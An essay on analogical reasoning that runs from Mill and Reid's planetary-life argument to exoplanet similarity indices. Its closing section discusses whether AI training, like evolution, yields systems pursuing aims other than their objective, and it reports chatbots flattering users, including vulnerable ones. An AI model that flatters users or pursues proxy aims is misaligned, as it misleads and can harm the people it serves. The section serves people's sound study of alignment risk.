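Some later philosophers have tried to say which properties make for resemblance in general. W. V. Quine, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), suggested that we are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection has made it fairly reliable. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with nourishing ones were less likely to leave descendants. This gives us some reason to prefer "bright" to "matched", at least for everyday purposes. It gives us much less reason to trust our sense of likeness about atoms or planets, because those judgments had no bearing on whether our ancestors survived. Quine thought that science gradually corrects our first impressions of likeness and that a mature science stops using a general notion of similarity. A chemist who can compare the molecules of two liquids, for example, does not need to ask how similar the liquids are overall.

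The American philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. He agreed that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing like each other. But he thought that only a small minority of properties, such as mass and electric charge, are natural in the strictest sense, and that physics identifies them. If we counted only those, we would leave out "matched" and "either two or five".

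Blumson objects that ordinary things don't usually resemble each other in such respects. A raven resembles a magpie because of its beak and feathers, and neither beaks nor feathers appear in fundamental physics. We therefore need a longer list of natural properties, which he argues is surprisingly hard to draw up by a general rule. If we admit every property that at least one thing has, we remove only the empty class from the table above, and any two things are still as alike as any other two. If we admit only properties that completely describe a thing, no two different things share one, so all of them are equally unlike.

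He also tests a well-known proposal by the Australian philosopher David Armstrong that lies between these extremes. Armstrong accepted that if something is both white and square, and each of these is a genuine property, then being white and square is a genuine property too. But he rejected "either-or" properties. Suppose a tile is white and square. A thing is white exactly when it is either white or both white and square. So being white is equivalent to an either-or combination of two genuine properties, and Armstrong's rule excludes it. The same argument excludes being square. The tile therefore has at most one genuine property, and no two different things share any.

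This argument, which Blumson takes from John Bacon, treats "white" as an either-or property because it is logically equivalent to one. Armstrong's defenders could look for a stricter definition of "either-or", but it would have to depend on more than which words happen to be short in English.

If somebody produced a complete list of natural properties, with a rule for dividing them, we could keep Mill's rule as he wrote it. We could compare two things item by item, and everyone would get the same fraction. At present, we add a property to such a list because some science has found it useful for explaining and predicting things. So we have to know which properties are relevant before we can count them, and we learn this field by field.

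### Weighing instead of counting

We could also give some properties more weight than others, which is the solution Blumson prefers. Counting only the properties on a list of natural ones is a special case, where those properties have a weight of one and the rest have zero. For Goodman, a property's weight reflects how important it is to the person making the comparison, whereas for Lewis it reflects how natural the property really is.

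Weights can solve the problem of division. Suppose we give conduction by metals a weight of six, because we think it matters a great deal to whether points will attract lightning, and give Franklin's other eleven agreements and the critic's three differences a weight of one each. The agreements then have 17 of the total weight of 20, or 0.85. If somebody splits conduction into six separate metals, each gets a weight of one, and the result is still 0.85. Weights can also deal with dependence if we give each property only the weight it adds to those already listed. Starting fires would add very little if melting metals were already on the list. We can correct some bad selections by giving irrelevant agreements no weight, but weighting can't restore a difference that someone has left out.

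Explaining where the weights come from is harder. Blumson first considers a simple rule that treats them somewhat like probabilities. The more things a property could apply to, the less weight it has, and we measure how widely an either-or property could apply by adding up the figures for its parts. But suppose that red and yellow are equally natural, and so are orange and purple. The rule would then give "red or orange" the same weight as "yellow or purple". "Red or orange" should have more, because red and orange things look alike while yellow and purple things don't. Blumson therefore weakens the rule so that it only sets limits on the weights. To set the weights correctly within those limits, we still have to know that red is like orange.

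He admits that properties that come in degrees are still a difficulty. A two-kilogram object is more like a three-kilogram object than like a ten-kilogram one, so some property that only the first two share, such as being between one and four kilograms, must have positive weight. But they also share the properties of being between one and 3.5 kilograms, between one and 3.6, and so on without end. Each of these more specific properties has at least as much weight as the first, so the total is infinite and the proportion is undefined.

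If we weigh properties instead of counting them, we still compare a total for the resemblances with a total for the differences, as Mill's rule does. But we lose his reason for turning the result into a probability, which was that unknown properties should agree about as often as known ones. If the resemblances have 0.85 of the weight, we can't infer that about 85% of unknown properties will agree, because we chose the weights. A weight also has to change with the property we want to infer, because a flag's colour is good evidence of which country it belongs to but almost no evidence of whether it will shrink in the wash.

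The most defensible weights are probably the ones we used for the competing origins of a vase. For each property, we ask how much more likely it would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false, given what is already on the list. Smelling of sulphur then has a high weight for Franklin, and giving light has a low one. These weights support a probability if we also have a starting one, but they have little to do with counting, because setting them requires knowing things like how often things that aren't electrical smell of sulphur.

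### Counting causes or relations

Mary Hesse requires a causal connection between properties in the source case. This greatly reduces the problem of selection, because whether one property causes another doesn't depend on who draws up the list. But her requirement replaces counting properties with knowing what causes what.

Aristotle's practice was much the same. He held that any shared attribute adds something to a likeness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he usually defended particular analogies by stating a causal principle that covered both things. For example, he compared the saltiness of the sea with that of sweat, arguing that everything that grows leaves a burnt, earthy residue, which makes both salty. His argument depended on this principle and didn't require a list of the ways in which the sea is like sweat. But the principle was false, which shows that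 a judgment about relevance can be wrong because the theory behind it is wrong.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory still counts resemblances, but with restrictions. It distinguishes simple properties, which belong to one thing, from relations between things and from higher-order relations, which connect other relations. "The sun attracts the planets" states a relation, and "the planets orbit the sun *because* it attracts them" states a higher-order one. On this view, an analogy is better if it matches a whole system of connected relations, and a property in such a system is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. A computer program, the structure-mapping engine, finds the best match between two descriptions and scores it this way.

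Under the theory, Franklin's twelve agreements would count for little, since he lists them separately and doesn't say how they are connected. The theory would also undervalue many arguments in archaeology. In the Peruvian Andes, archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche clay pots. Potters in Peru today mark their pots so they can find their own when several potters share a kiln, and the archaeologists inferred that the old marks had the same purpose. Their argument starts from a surface resemblance between the two sets of marks.

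The program also has the problem of division, because it scores descriptions of things. In early versions, researchers wrote the descriptions by hand, and someone who wanted a better match could connect more of the facts with "because". Later versions derive their descriptions from ordinary text, which removes the researcher's choices but not the writer's. The encyclopedia's article points out that we can describe a bad analogy, such as the one between swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length, in a way that gives it a great deal of structure. Counting relations is useful when we have reason to think that the relations in our description are the ones that produce the result, but the score can't show whether they are.

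### Fixing the list in advance

One way to keep a plain count is to settle the list of properties before anyone makes a comparison. Suppose botanists agree on 20 characters for comparing plants, such as leaf shape and number of petals. The choice may be fairly arbitrary. But over the years they compare thousands of pairs of plants on these characters and record whether the two plants in each pair also agree in having poisonous sap. If pairs with 18 matching characters agree about the sap 95 per cent of the time, the botanists can use this figure for a new pair with 18 matches.

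The three problems now do much less harm. Another botanist might have divided the characters differently, but everyone who uses this list divides them the same way. If some characters depend on others, the record already reflects that. Nobody can add a convenient resemblance after seeing the plants, which was Peirce's worry about the poets. A count of 18 is like a mark in a school examination. The examiners could have set other questions and allotted the marks differently, but if they use the same paper for many years, they can find out how well people with a given mark do later.

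The figure of 95 per cent comes from the record, though, not from the fraction 18 in 20. It might equally have been 60 per cent, and for another property, such as whether the plant is growing in a pot, the count would be no use at all. The botanists also need many past comparisons in which they know whether the inferred property was present. Astronomers have made numerical indices of how closely a planet resembles the earth, but they can't yet check how often planets with a given score have inhabitants, because the earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life.

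## Reid's argument that the planets are inhabited

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* calls Reid (1710–1796) the father of common sense philosophy. His argument that the planets are inhabited takes up one paragraph of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He offers it as a fairly respectable analogy before warning readers about much worse ones.

### The five resemblances

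Reid compares the earth with Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. Like the earth, they all go round the sun, though at different distances and in different periods, and get their light from it. Several of them turn on their axes, and so must have day and night. Some have moons, which give them light when the sun is down. They are all subject to the same law of gravitation.

From "all this similitude" Reid concludes that it is "not unreasonable to think" that these planets may have living creatures of various orders. He adds that there is "some probability" in this. His preface is bolder, since there he calls it "very probable" that the planets may be "the habitation of animated beings". He could mean that they very probably have inhabitants, or only that they very probably could. (The preface also counts seven planets including the earth, while the chapter names only six. The missing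 one is presumably Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781.)

The argument was already old. In *New Conjectures Concerning the Planetary Worlds, Their Inhabitants and Productions* (1698), the Dutch astronomer Huygens called it "not improbable" that the other planets have their own "Dress and Furniture", and perhaps inhabitants too. His evidence included the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, and the plains and hills on our moon.

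Reid's five resemblances are weak evidence that the planets are inhabited, because so many things have them. The asteroid Ida, which is about 60 kilometres long, matches the earth in all five respects, and nobody thinks it has inhabitants. It orbits the sun, gets its light from the sun, turns on its axis, is subject to gravitation and has a tiny moon, which the Galileo spacecraft photographed in 1993.

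Reid couldn't have known that the asteroid Ida has a moon, but he may also have given moons more weight than we do. He writes that the planets' moons "serve to give them light in the absence of the sun". Reid believed in a "Maker and Governor of the universe", and if such a maker gave Jupiter moons to light it, presumably someone lives there to use the light. Reid doesn't spell this step out, but moons are much more relevant to whether a planet is inhabited for anyone who shares his belief than for anyone who doesn't.

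### Reid's warnings

Reid thinks an analogy can make its conclusion considerably probable if the two things are very alike and there is reason to think the same laws govern them. Physicians rely on such analogies when they expect a treatment that cured one patient to cure another, and so do people who expect similar causes to bring peace or poverty to different nations. The planets meet his condition only in part, because the law he mentions is gravitation, which determines how a planet moves and has very little to do with whether anything grows on it.

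He then warns that people tend to see more likeness between things than there really is. Ancient anatomists, for example, seldom dissected human bodies. They dissected the animals whose insides they thought most like ours, and later anatomists found many mistakes in the results. Reid says that conclusions from analogy therefore stand on "a slippery foundation", and that we should never rely on them when we can get more direct evidence. Mill gives similar advice, but he also wants the inquirer to use the analogy to find that evidence.

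Reid worried most about analogies between the mind and physical things. Some philosophers had likened a person's motives to weights on a balance. A balance with equal weights can't tip either way, so they concluded that a hungry ass between two equally inviting bundles of hay would starve. Reid considers this one of the most striking likenesses between matter and mind, but too weak to support any argument, because a balance, unlike an ass, is dead and inactive. Even a very apt analogy can prove nothing if the two things differ in the respect that matters.

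Reid also describes a safer use of analogy, which he admired in Bishop Butler's defence of religion. If an objection to a belief would count equally against something we know to be true, the objection fails. Suppose someone claims that nothing could live on a planet without sunlight. We can answer that animals live around hot springs on the dark ocean floor. This removes a reason for thinking the planet can't have life, but doesn't show that it does. Reid claims only a little more than this when he says it is "not unreasonable" to think the planets may be inhabited.

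### Mill's two discussions

Mill doesn't name Reid in his chapter on analogy, though later writers often discuss the two together. He first considers the moon, and argues that because it lacks air and water, its other resemblances to the earth count against life there. He then writes that some planets are much more like the earth. They have atmospheres and clouds, and therefore water or something like it, and they seem to have snow at their poles. On average they are much hotter or colder than the earth, but parts of them may be no more extreme than places where people live. He doesn't say which planets he means, but the snow suggests Mars, whose white polar spots Herschel had explained as ice and snow in 1784.

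Mill lists average light and heat, speed of rotation, density and strength of gravity as ways the planets differ from the Earth. He calls these differences "of a secondary kind", so he finds a "decided preponderance" in favour of inhabitants. But he gives it only "trifling weight", because people knew only a tiny part of what there was to know about the planets.

Mill's list is better than Reid's, because air, water and moderate temperatures matter to every animal we know. But by Mill's own standard, the argument isn't quite one from analogy. In Book V of the *System*, on fallacies, he says that if we have "the slightest reason to suppose any real connexion" between the shared property and the inferred one, we are no longer reasoning by analogy. Mill did have a reason to connect air and water with life, and he had just used it to argue against life on the moon. Part of the case for the planets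 was therefore an induction, though not a strong one, because water removes an obstacle to life without producing it.

Mill returns to the planets in Book V, with a list of resemblances much closer to Reid's. Like the earth, the planets travel in elliptical orbits, attract one another, are nearly spherical and turn on their axes. Nobody knows whether any of these properties is connected with having inhabitants, so by Mill's usual reasoning they make inhabitants a little more probable. He calls the increase "non-assignable and generally small" and says that analogy can never provide more.

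To show what would provide more, he imagines someone discovering that turning on an axis helps to cause animal life. He says he has deliberately chosen "an absurd supposition". (It is less absurd now. Scientists who model the climates of planets have found that the speed of rotation affects the winds and clouds, and through them the temperature at the surface.)

Mill distinguishes two mistakes in using analogies. The first is to overrate an argument that has some slight force. Mill blames this on a poor imagination, though people usually blame a lively one, because someone who can think of only a few analogies will make too much of them. The second, which he considers the true fallacy of false analogy, is to rely on a resemblance when the evidence shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. His example is the defence of absolute monarchy on the ground that fathers rule their families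 well. Mill replies that when a father does rule well, it is because he loves his children and knows more than they do. A despot has neither advantage and shares only the father's freedom from control, which does no good in a family either.

By these standards, Reid's argument wasn't a false analogy in 1785, since nobody had shown that orbits, moons and rotation have nothing to do with life. But anyone who concluded from it that the planets are probably inhabited would have overrated it, and Reid comes close to doing so in his preface.

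### Stebbing's kinder verdict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher Susan Stebbing, author of *A Modern Introduction to Logic* (1930), wrote in 1933 that Reid's argument was "suggestive" and "not unplausible" because its conclusion is weak. The encyclopedia contrasts her with Mill, who seems to reject the argument because we know so little about the planets. It uses the pair to show that two sensible guidelines can lead to different verdicts. One is that weak conclusions are easier to support, and the other is that ignorance weakens an analogy.

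Reid's conclusion is weak in two ways. First, he claims very little, since he writes of living creatures in general. "There is something alive on at least one of these five planets" is a much weaker claim than "there are people on Jupiter". If each of the five had a 2 per cent chance of having life, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them did would be nearly 10 per cent. Second, he doesn't commit himself to the conclusion, since he says only that the planets *may* have living creatures.

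Stebbing and Mill probably don't disagree about the evidence. Suppose they both thought that the resemblances raise the chance of life on Mars from 3 per cent to 4. Mill could call the increase trifling, because he would be judging how much the argument adds. Stebbing could still say that a 4 per cent chance is enough to make the idea not implausible, if she were judging only whether it is worth considering.

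On her defence, though, Reid's conclusion is safe largely because it needs so little support. Our ignorance of the planets greatly weakens an argument that they do have life, but not the claim that they may. If anything, it strengthens that claim, because the less we know about a planet, the harder it is to rule anything out. But we could say that a planet may have life even if we knew nothing about it, so the claim hardly needs the five resemblances.

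In practice, though, the argument was more useful to Stebbing's generation than to Mill's, because they had better ways of checking it. A suggestive argument is useful only if someone can act on the suggestion, and Mill thought that the planets were beyond further observation and experiment. By 1933, astronomers had learned to identify gases from the light that planets reflect, and in 1932 Walter Adams and Theodore Dunham had found carbon dioxide on Venus.

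### Whewell and Brewster

Mill was more cautious than the astronomers of his day. Crowe, in *William Whewell, the Plurality of Worlds, and the Modern Solar System*, reports that astronomers in the first half of the nineteenth century generally thought intelligent beings lived on the planets and their moons. The most prominent attack on this view came ten years after Mill's *System*, from William Whewell, the Cambridge philosopher of science whose account of induction Mill had criticised there.

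Whewell once shared the common view. daviddarling.info's *Whewell, William (1794–1866)* quotes an 1827 sermon in which he took the resemblances between the earth and other worlds to suggest that those worlds might have inhabitants too. He added that the microscope had revealed myriads of animals in a drop of water, which should enlarge our idea of the extent of God's care for living things. But in *Of the Plurality of Worlds* (1853), published anonymously, he argued that there was no life anywhere else in the universe.

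Whewell's most original argument came from geology, to which *The Plurality of Worlds* gives two chapters. The rocks showed that the earth had existed for ages before there were any people on it. He reasoned that if so much time could pass without intelligent inhabitants, a great deal of space could be without them too.

This does more damage to Reid's argument than it may seem to. Throughout those ages the earth went round the sun, turned on its axis, had a moon and obeyed the law of gravitation, and there was nobody on it. All five of Reid's resemblances together are therefore not enough to produce people. If we go back far enough, they weren't enough to produce life of any kind. Mill would call this elimination, and it required no knowledge of other planets, because the earth's own past provided the comparison. (A hopeful reader could draw a different moral, that the other planets are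 going through the same stages and their inhabitants are still to come.)

Whewell also went through the planets one at a time. *Of the Plurality of Worlds* treats the idea that they are inhabited as a guess that later exploration would have to confirm or discredit. No "moderately cautious man", he wrote, could think it so probable that it needed no further proof. He took Jupiter and Saturn to be mostly water and vapour because they weigh so little for their size. He thought Jupiter could have, at most, some soft, boneless creatures.

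The Scottish physicist David Brewster replied to Whewell in *More Worlds Than One* (1854). He thought it incredible that God would have made such large and splendid bodies for no purpose. He answered Whewell's objections about cold and gravity by supposing that God had fitted the inhabitants to their surroundings. They might, for example, live in underground cities warmed by the planet's interior. Whewell added a dialogue to his second edition to answer his critics.

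Brewster's reply answers every difference between Jupiter and the earth, but it also makes the resemblances useless. If God can fit creatures to any conditions, we have no more reason to expect them on a planet like the earth than on one unlike it. The argument then rests entirely on the premise that God wouldn't leave a planet empty. That premise was hard to defend once geologists had shown that the earth had gone without people for so long.

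### What the spacecraft found

Spacecraft have visited all of Reid's planets, and nobody has confirmed life on any of them. The planets are inhospitable for several reasons, and when Mill published his rule in 1843, astronomers could know much more about some of these reasons than others.

| Difference from the earth | Position in 1843 |
|---|---|
| Jupiter gets about a twenty-seventh of the earth's sunlight, and Saturn about a ninetieth | Known |
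| Jupiter and Saturn have no solid ground | Knowable, at least roughly, from their low density |
| The air on Mars has less than a hundredth of the pressure of ours | Partly knowable, because stars hardly dimmed as Mars passed close to them, but nobody could measure the pressure |
| The surface of Venus is at about 465 degrees Celsius | Unsuspected |
| Venus takes 243 days to turn once on its axis | Unsuspected, because astronomers believed that it took about 23 hours |
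| Mars has no global magnetic field to shield its air | Unsuspected |

The facts known at the time were nearly enough to settle whether Jupiter and Saturn are inhabited. Isaac Newton had calculated in 1687 that both are much less dense than the earth, and Whewell used their low density to argue that they can't be solid worlds like ours. He wrongly thought they were made largely of water, when they are mostly hydrogen and helium, but he was right that they have no solid surface to stand on. Mill had put density among the differences "of a secondary kind". He may have been thinking mainly of Mars and Venus, which are much closer to the earth in density, but anyone who applied his list to Jupiter would have given too little weight to the most important clue.

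Venus is the best case for Mill's discount. It is almost the same size as the earth, with similar density and gravity. It has an atmosphere, and astronomers believed that its day was nearly as long as ours. Someone who counted resemblances in 1843 would have thought it an excellent place to look for life. In 1970 the Soviet probe Venera 7 landed there and measured a temperature high enough to melt lead. The pressure is about 90 times that on earth. Venus is so hot because its thick atmosphere of carbon dioxide lets in sunlight and traps the warmth. The French mathematician Joseph Fourier had suggested in the 1820s that air keeps the earth warm in a similar way, but nobody measured how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat until John Tyndall did in 1859.

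Venus also supports Reid's warning about imagined likenesses. Astronomers had concluded from faint markings on the planet that it rotates once in about 23 hours, but radar showed in the 1960s that this figure was wrong by a factor of about 250. Mill's rule does not account for resemblances that people have accepted by mistake.

Mars turned out to be somewhere in between. In 1965 the American probe Mariner 4 found a cratered surface under very thin air. Mill's snow was partly right, because the polar caps do contain frozen water, but the frost that spreads each winter and shrinks each spring is mostly frozen carbon dioxide. (His phrase "or some fluid analogous to it" was a wise precaution.)

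Several of the unknown differences probably result from a known one, the size of Mars. Mars has about half the earth's diameter, and a small planet loses its internal heat sooner. Its magnetic field died out about four billion years ago, and particles from the sun then stripped away much of its air. This fits Mill's claim that unknown differences will, on average, bear some proportion to known ones. But Venus, the planet closest to the earth in size and density, has a far more hostile surface than Mars.

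### Looking for life on Mars

Scientists now look for microbes rather than inhabitants, mostly microbes that might have lived when Mars was warmer and wetter. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a rock called Cheyava Falls, in a dry river valley that once fed a lake in Jezero crater. The rock is a mudstone with small, pale, dark-rimmed spots that scientists nicknamed leopard spots.

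Joel Hurowitz and colleagues described the find in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (2025). The mudstone contains organic carbon, and the spots appear to contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth these minerals often form in wet mud when microbes feed on organic matter and use iron and sulphur much as we use oxygen. They can also form without life, but the known ways of making the sulphide without microbes generally need more heat than the rock seems to have had. The paper calls the spots a potential biosignature, meaning that living things might have made them but more evidence is needed to find out.

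This is also an argument from analogy, with mud on earth as the source and mud on Mars as the target. It is much better than Reid's, because geologists have studied how such spots form on earth and can say what the alternative explanation would have to be. Its strength depends mainly on how often lifeless mud produces the same minerals at low temperatures. Nobody knows this well, but researchers can investigate it in the laboratory.

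The other recent evidence comes from the Curiosity rover, in Gale crater. In 2025 Caroline Freissinet and colleagues reported that a very old mudstone contains chains of ten to twelve carbon atoms, which may be the remains of fatty acids. Living things make fatty acids, but so do some chemical reactions that don't involve life. In February 2026 Alexander Pavlov and colleagues estimated how much of this material the rock must have held before radiation destroyed most of it. They concluded that the lifeless sources they considered, such as meteorites, couldn't easily account for so much. Their estimate depends on how quickly radiation breaks down such molecules in Martian rock, which is still uncertain.

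Scientists would like to examine the Jezero sample in laboratories on earth, in keeping with Reid's preference for direct evidence, but it is still on Mars. The spending bill that the US Congress passed in January 2026 didn't fund NASA's existing programme for bringing it back. China plans to launch a mission in about 2028 to collect samples from a different part of the planet.

### The Earth Similarity Index

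Astronomers have also found more than 6,000 planets around other stars. They know the size or mass of most of these planets and how much light each receives, but very little else. Reid was in roughly the same position. Some astronomers have responded by measuring how closely these planets resemble the earth.

The best-known measure is the Earth Similarity Index, which Dirk Schulze-Makuch and colleagues proposed in *A Two-Tiered Approach to Assessing the Habitability of Exoplanets* (2011). It uses a planet's radius, density, escape velocity (the speed something needs to leave the planet for good) and surface temperature. For each property, let *x* be the planet's value, *e* the earth's value, *w* a weight and *n* the number of properties, which is four. The index is the product of four factors of this form:

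(1 − |*x* − *e*| / (*x* + *e*))^(*w*/*n*)

A planet that matched the earth exactly would score 1, and one that was utterly different would score close to 0. The weights are 0.57 for radius, 1.07 for density, 0.70 for escape velocity and 5.58 for temperature. Temperature therefore has about 70 per cent of the total weight. (Escape velocity follows from radius and density, so the index partly counts the same likeness twice.)

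Schulze-Makuch and colleagues chose a range of values to count as earthlike for each property, then set the property's weight so that a planet near the edge of the range would score about 0.8. The temperature range, 0 to 50 degrees, is narrow, so temperature has a large weight. Choosing the ranges builds a judgement about what life needs into a formula that looks neutral.

Mars scores 0.70 and Venus 0.44. Venus would score about 0.98 on radius, density and escape velocity alone, but its surface is at about 735 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and the earth's is at 288. That difference gives a factor of about 0.45, which lowers the total to 0.44.

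We know how hot Venus is because probes have landed there. For a planet around another star, astronomers can usually calculate only the temperature its star's light would give it without any warming by its atmosphere. That temperature would be about 232 kelvins for Venus, 210 for Mars and 255 for the earth. Putting these figures into the same formula gives a very different result.

| Planet | Index with measured surface temperature | Index with temperature from sunlight alone |
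|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Mars | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A distant twin of Venus would therefore look almost like a second Earth and rank well above a twin of Mars. The mistake comes from one unexplored property, the atmosphere, and measuring the radius more precisely wouldn't correct it.

Elizabeth Tasker and colleagues made a similar criticism in *The language of exoplanet ranking metrics needs to change* (2017). They pointed out that a planet can be like the earth in size and in the light it receives without being habitable, and that astronomers know too little about the surface conditions on these planets to rank them by habitability. They objected especially to the language, because people who hear that a planet is 90 per cent similar to the earth tend to assume it is probably a good place to live.

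Schulze-Makuch and colleagues proposed a separate index for habitability, the second tier in their title, and never claimed that the similarity index measures it. The second index scores a world on whether it has a stable surface, a source of energy, suitable chemistry and a liquid in which reactions can take place. Saturn's moon Titan scores only 0.24 for similarity to the earth because it is small, light and extremely cold. But it has lakes of liquid methane and a great deal of organic chemistry, and it ranks above Mars on the second index. Europa and Enceladus, icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn, are also poor matches for the earth, but many scientists think they are among the best places to look for life because they have oceans of liquid water under the ice. In his argument, Reid treats the moons of other planets only as sources of light, though in his preface he wonders what beings may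 inhabit them.

A similarity index could still serve as a guide-post by helping astronomers decide which planets to observe first. But the planets most like the earth on a few measurements aren't necessarily those where another observation would tell us the most. The table suggests that finding out what a planet's atmosphere is made of would be more useful than finding another planet of the right size.

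More recent work has tried to do without overall similarity. In *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability of Solar System and Extraterrestrial Worlds*, Daniel Apai and colleagues (2025) choose a particular kind of organism, such as a microbe that produces methane. They compare the conditions it needs with the conditions a world may have, taking into account how uncertain the world's conditions are, and calculate the probability that the world would suit the organism. This probability can be different for another organism on the same world. They don't estimate the probability that the organism, or anything else, lives there, because nobody knows how often life begins on a world that could support it.

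## Evolution and AI training: the resemblances and differences claimed

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms pass on their genes, and it produced human beings. Yet few people make passing on their genes their main aim in life, and hundreds of millions use contraception. Some writers on AI risk think training an AI system resembles natural selection, and infer that the system may also end up with aims other than the one its training rewarded.

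In Mill's terms, the source case, A, is natural selection producing human beings, and the target case, B, is training producing an AI system. The inferred property, *m*, is that the product pursues aims other than the one the process selected for. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, counting those that relatives carry. The equivalent in AI training is the training objective, the score that training adjusts the system to raise.

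### The two processes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers usually start with random parameters, give the network an example, such as the first half of a sentence, and score what it produces. A program then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would improve the score or worsen it, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. This is gradient descent. If θ stands for the parameters and *L* for the loss, a penalty that falls as the score rises, each step is

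θ(new) = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a huge number of times.

Natural selection happens when organisms vary, pass on some of the variation to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of it. Nobody calculates a slope. But in 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the average traits of a population change as if somebody had:

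Δz̄ = *G*∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, such as average height and beak length, and W̄ is the population's average fitness. *G* describes how much heritable variation there is in each trait and how the traits vary together. If a trait has no heritable variation, selection can't change it.

Both formulas describe small steps up a local slope, though people who have compared them in detail disagree about how closely they match, for instance in what determines the size of a step. Neither formula includes anything about what the resulting organism or AI wants.

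### The case for the comparison

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential account of the comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible systems for one that scores well. They pointed out that the system it finds may also search, by considering possible actions and picking the ones that best serve an objective of its own. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser. Natural selection produced one in the human brain, which plans how to get food, comfort and company. The resemblance they relied on is that one search can produce another. Because the outer search depends only on results, a planner with a different objective will do just as well if its plans score highly.

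In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used evolution to argue for what he called the sharp left turn. He expected AI systems to become much more capable in many fields at once, and thought that whatever had kept their behaviour acceptable until then would fail at the same time. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and for a long time both habits served their fitness. When people became able to reason about genes and offspring, they still ate and had sex for the same reasons as before, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

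Soares adds the resemblance that aims and score diverge as the product becomes more capable. He also predicts a sudden jump in ability and a failure of aims. Only the failure of aims is *m*, and either prediction can be accepted without the other.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, made the comparison central to the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They explain the mechanism more fully in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, using squirrels as an example. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed would need to understand winter, eating and mating, but its ancestors had to get through winters before any of them had a brain capable of that. Selection therefore favoured squirrels with a compulsion to hide nuts, which helped them survive without understanding why. The compulsion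 is crude, since squirrels leave more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain our liking for sweet things in the same way. For our ancestors, sweetness went with nutrition, and nutrition went with having children. It was much easier for selection to connect the taste of sugar to pleasure than to build in a concept of nutrition and a desire for it. Now that we can make our own food, the sweetest things we can eat are bad for us. (They concede in a note that knowing about nutrition does sometimes change what people eat.)

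They argue that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, so it may build in drives that nobody intended. They suspect this is why some chatbots flatter their users, even users at risk of psychosis. Training often rewarded flattery, and the systems seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter instead of a wish to help.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend entirely on such impulses. Even if gradient descent could produce only systems that plan coherently for the long term, the training examples would still fit two different aims: doing what really helps people and doing what makes people say that it helped. Similarly, we can't tell from full marks in every examination whether a student loves the subject or cares only about marks.

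### Selecting genomes and adjusting learners

The most common objection is that evolution shaped human minds less directly than training shapes an AI system. Selection acted on genomes, which build brains that can learn, and each brain then acquires most of its knowledge and many of its aims during a person's life. Training, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of the AI system itself.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, developed this objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Byrnes thinks the comparison has three parts. First, an outer process searches for an inner one. Second, the outer process does the real design work, so people looking at the result have no idea how it works. Third, the inner process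 is intelligent by itself, as a person can answer a question without waiting for natural selection to produce cleverer descendants. He expects at most two of these to hold for AGI.

His main reason is that people design learning algorithms. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, and didn't breed thousands of machines and keep the ones that flew best. People invented every well-known learning method in AI. Searching blindly for a new one would also be very slow, because each candidate would have to learn about the world from scratch before anyone could tell whether it was any good. If that took months, the search would produce too little information to design anything complicated.

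Byrnes prefers to match the human genome with the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning with training, and an adult's thinking with the trained system. Natural selection then corresponds to the programmers. His evidence is that the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has over 100 trillion connections between its cells. Even if the number of connections doesn't measure stored knowledge, he thinks nearly everything an adult knows must come from learning.

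Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the same distinction and draws a stronger conclusion from it. He had applied it to human aims in 2022, when he argued that the way a person's experiences shape their aims is a far better guide to AI than evolution is. He guessed that evolution deserved about 4 per cent of the weight in predictions about AI. Byrnes makes no such claim about the outcome. He expected it to be very difficult to give an AGI the right aims under either picture, and objected that people were preparing for the less likely one.

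Defenders of the comparison have two replies. One is to match the parts differently. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, but it can pick up a new task from a few examples from a user. We could match the parameters with the genome, and what the chatbot works out during the conversation with lifetime learning. This restores the two levels but not the proportions, because a genome contains almost none of what a person knows, while the parameters contain most of what a chatbot knows.

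Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution would plausibly hold after all if training produced a system that started out with broad knowledge and could extend it indefinitely by itself. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had part of this ability, but he doubted that developers would get the rest this way.

The other reply is that the number of levels doesn't matter. Defenders say they need evolution only as an example of a process that selected for one thing and produced a creature that wants another. Pope answers that calling both processes "optimisation" doesn't show that they have the same causes, and that a lesson from one applies to the other only if they do.

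### What our ancestors couldn't think about

Pope also argued in 2022 that selection never had a chance to make people care about inclusive genetic fitness. No early human had the concept, so none could have valued it more than others did, and selection can't act where there is no variation. In Lande's formula, the entry in *G* for caring about fitness would be zero, so that trait would not change however steep the slope was.

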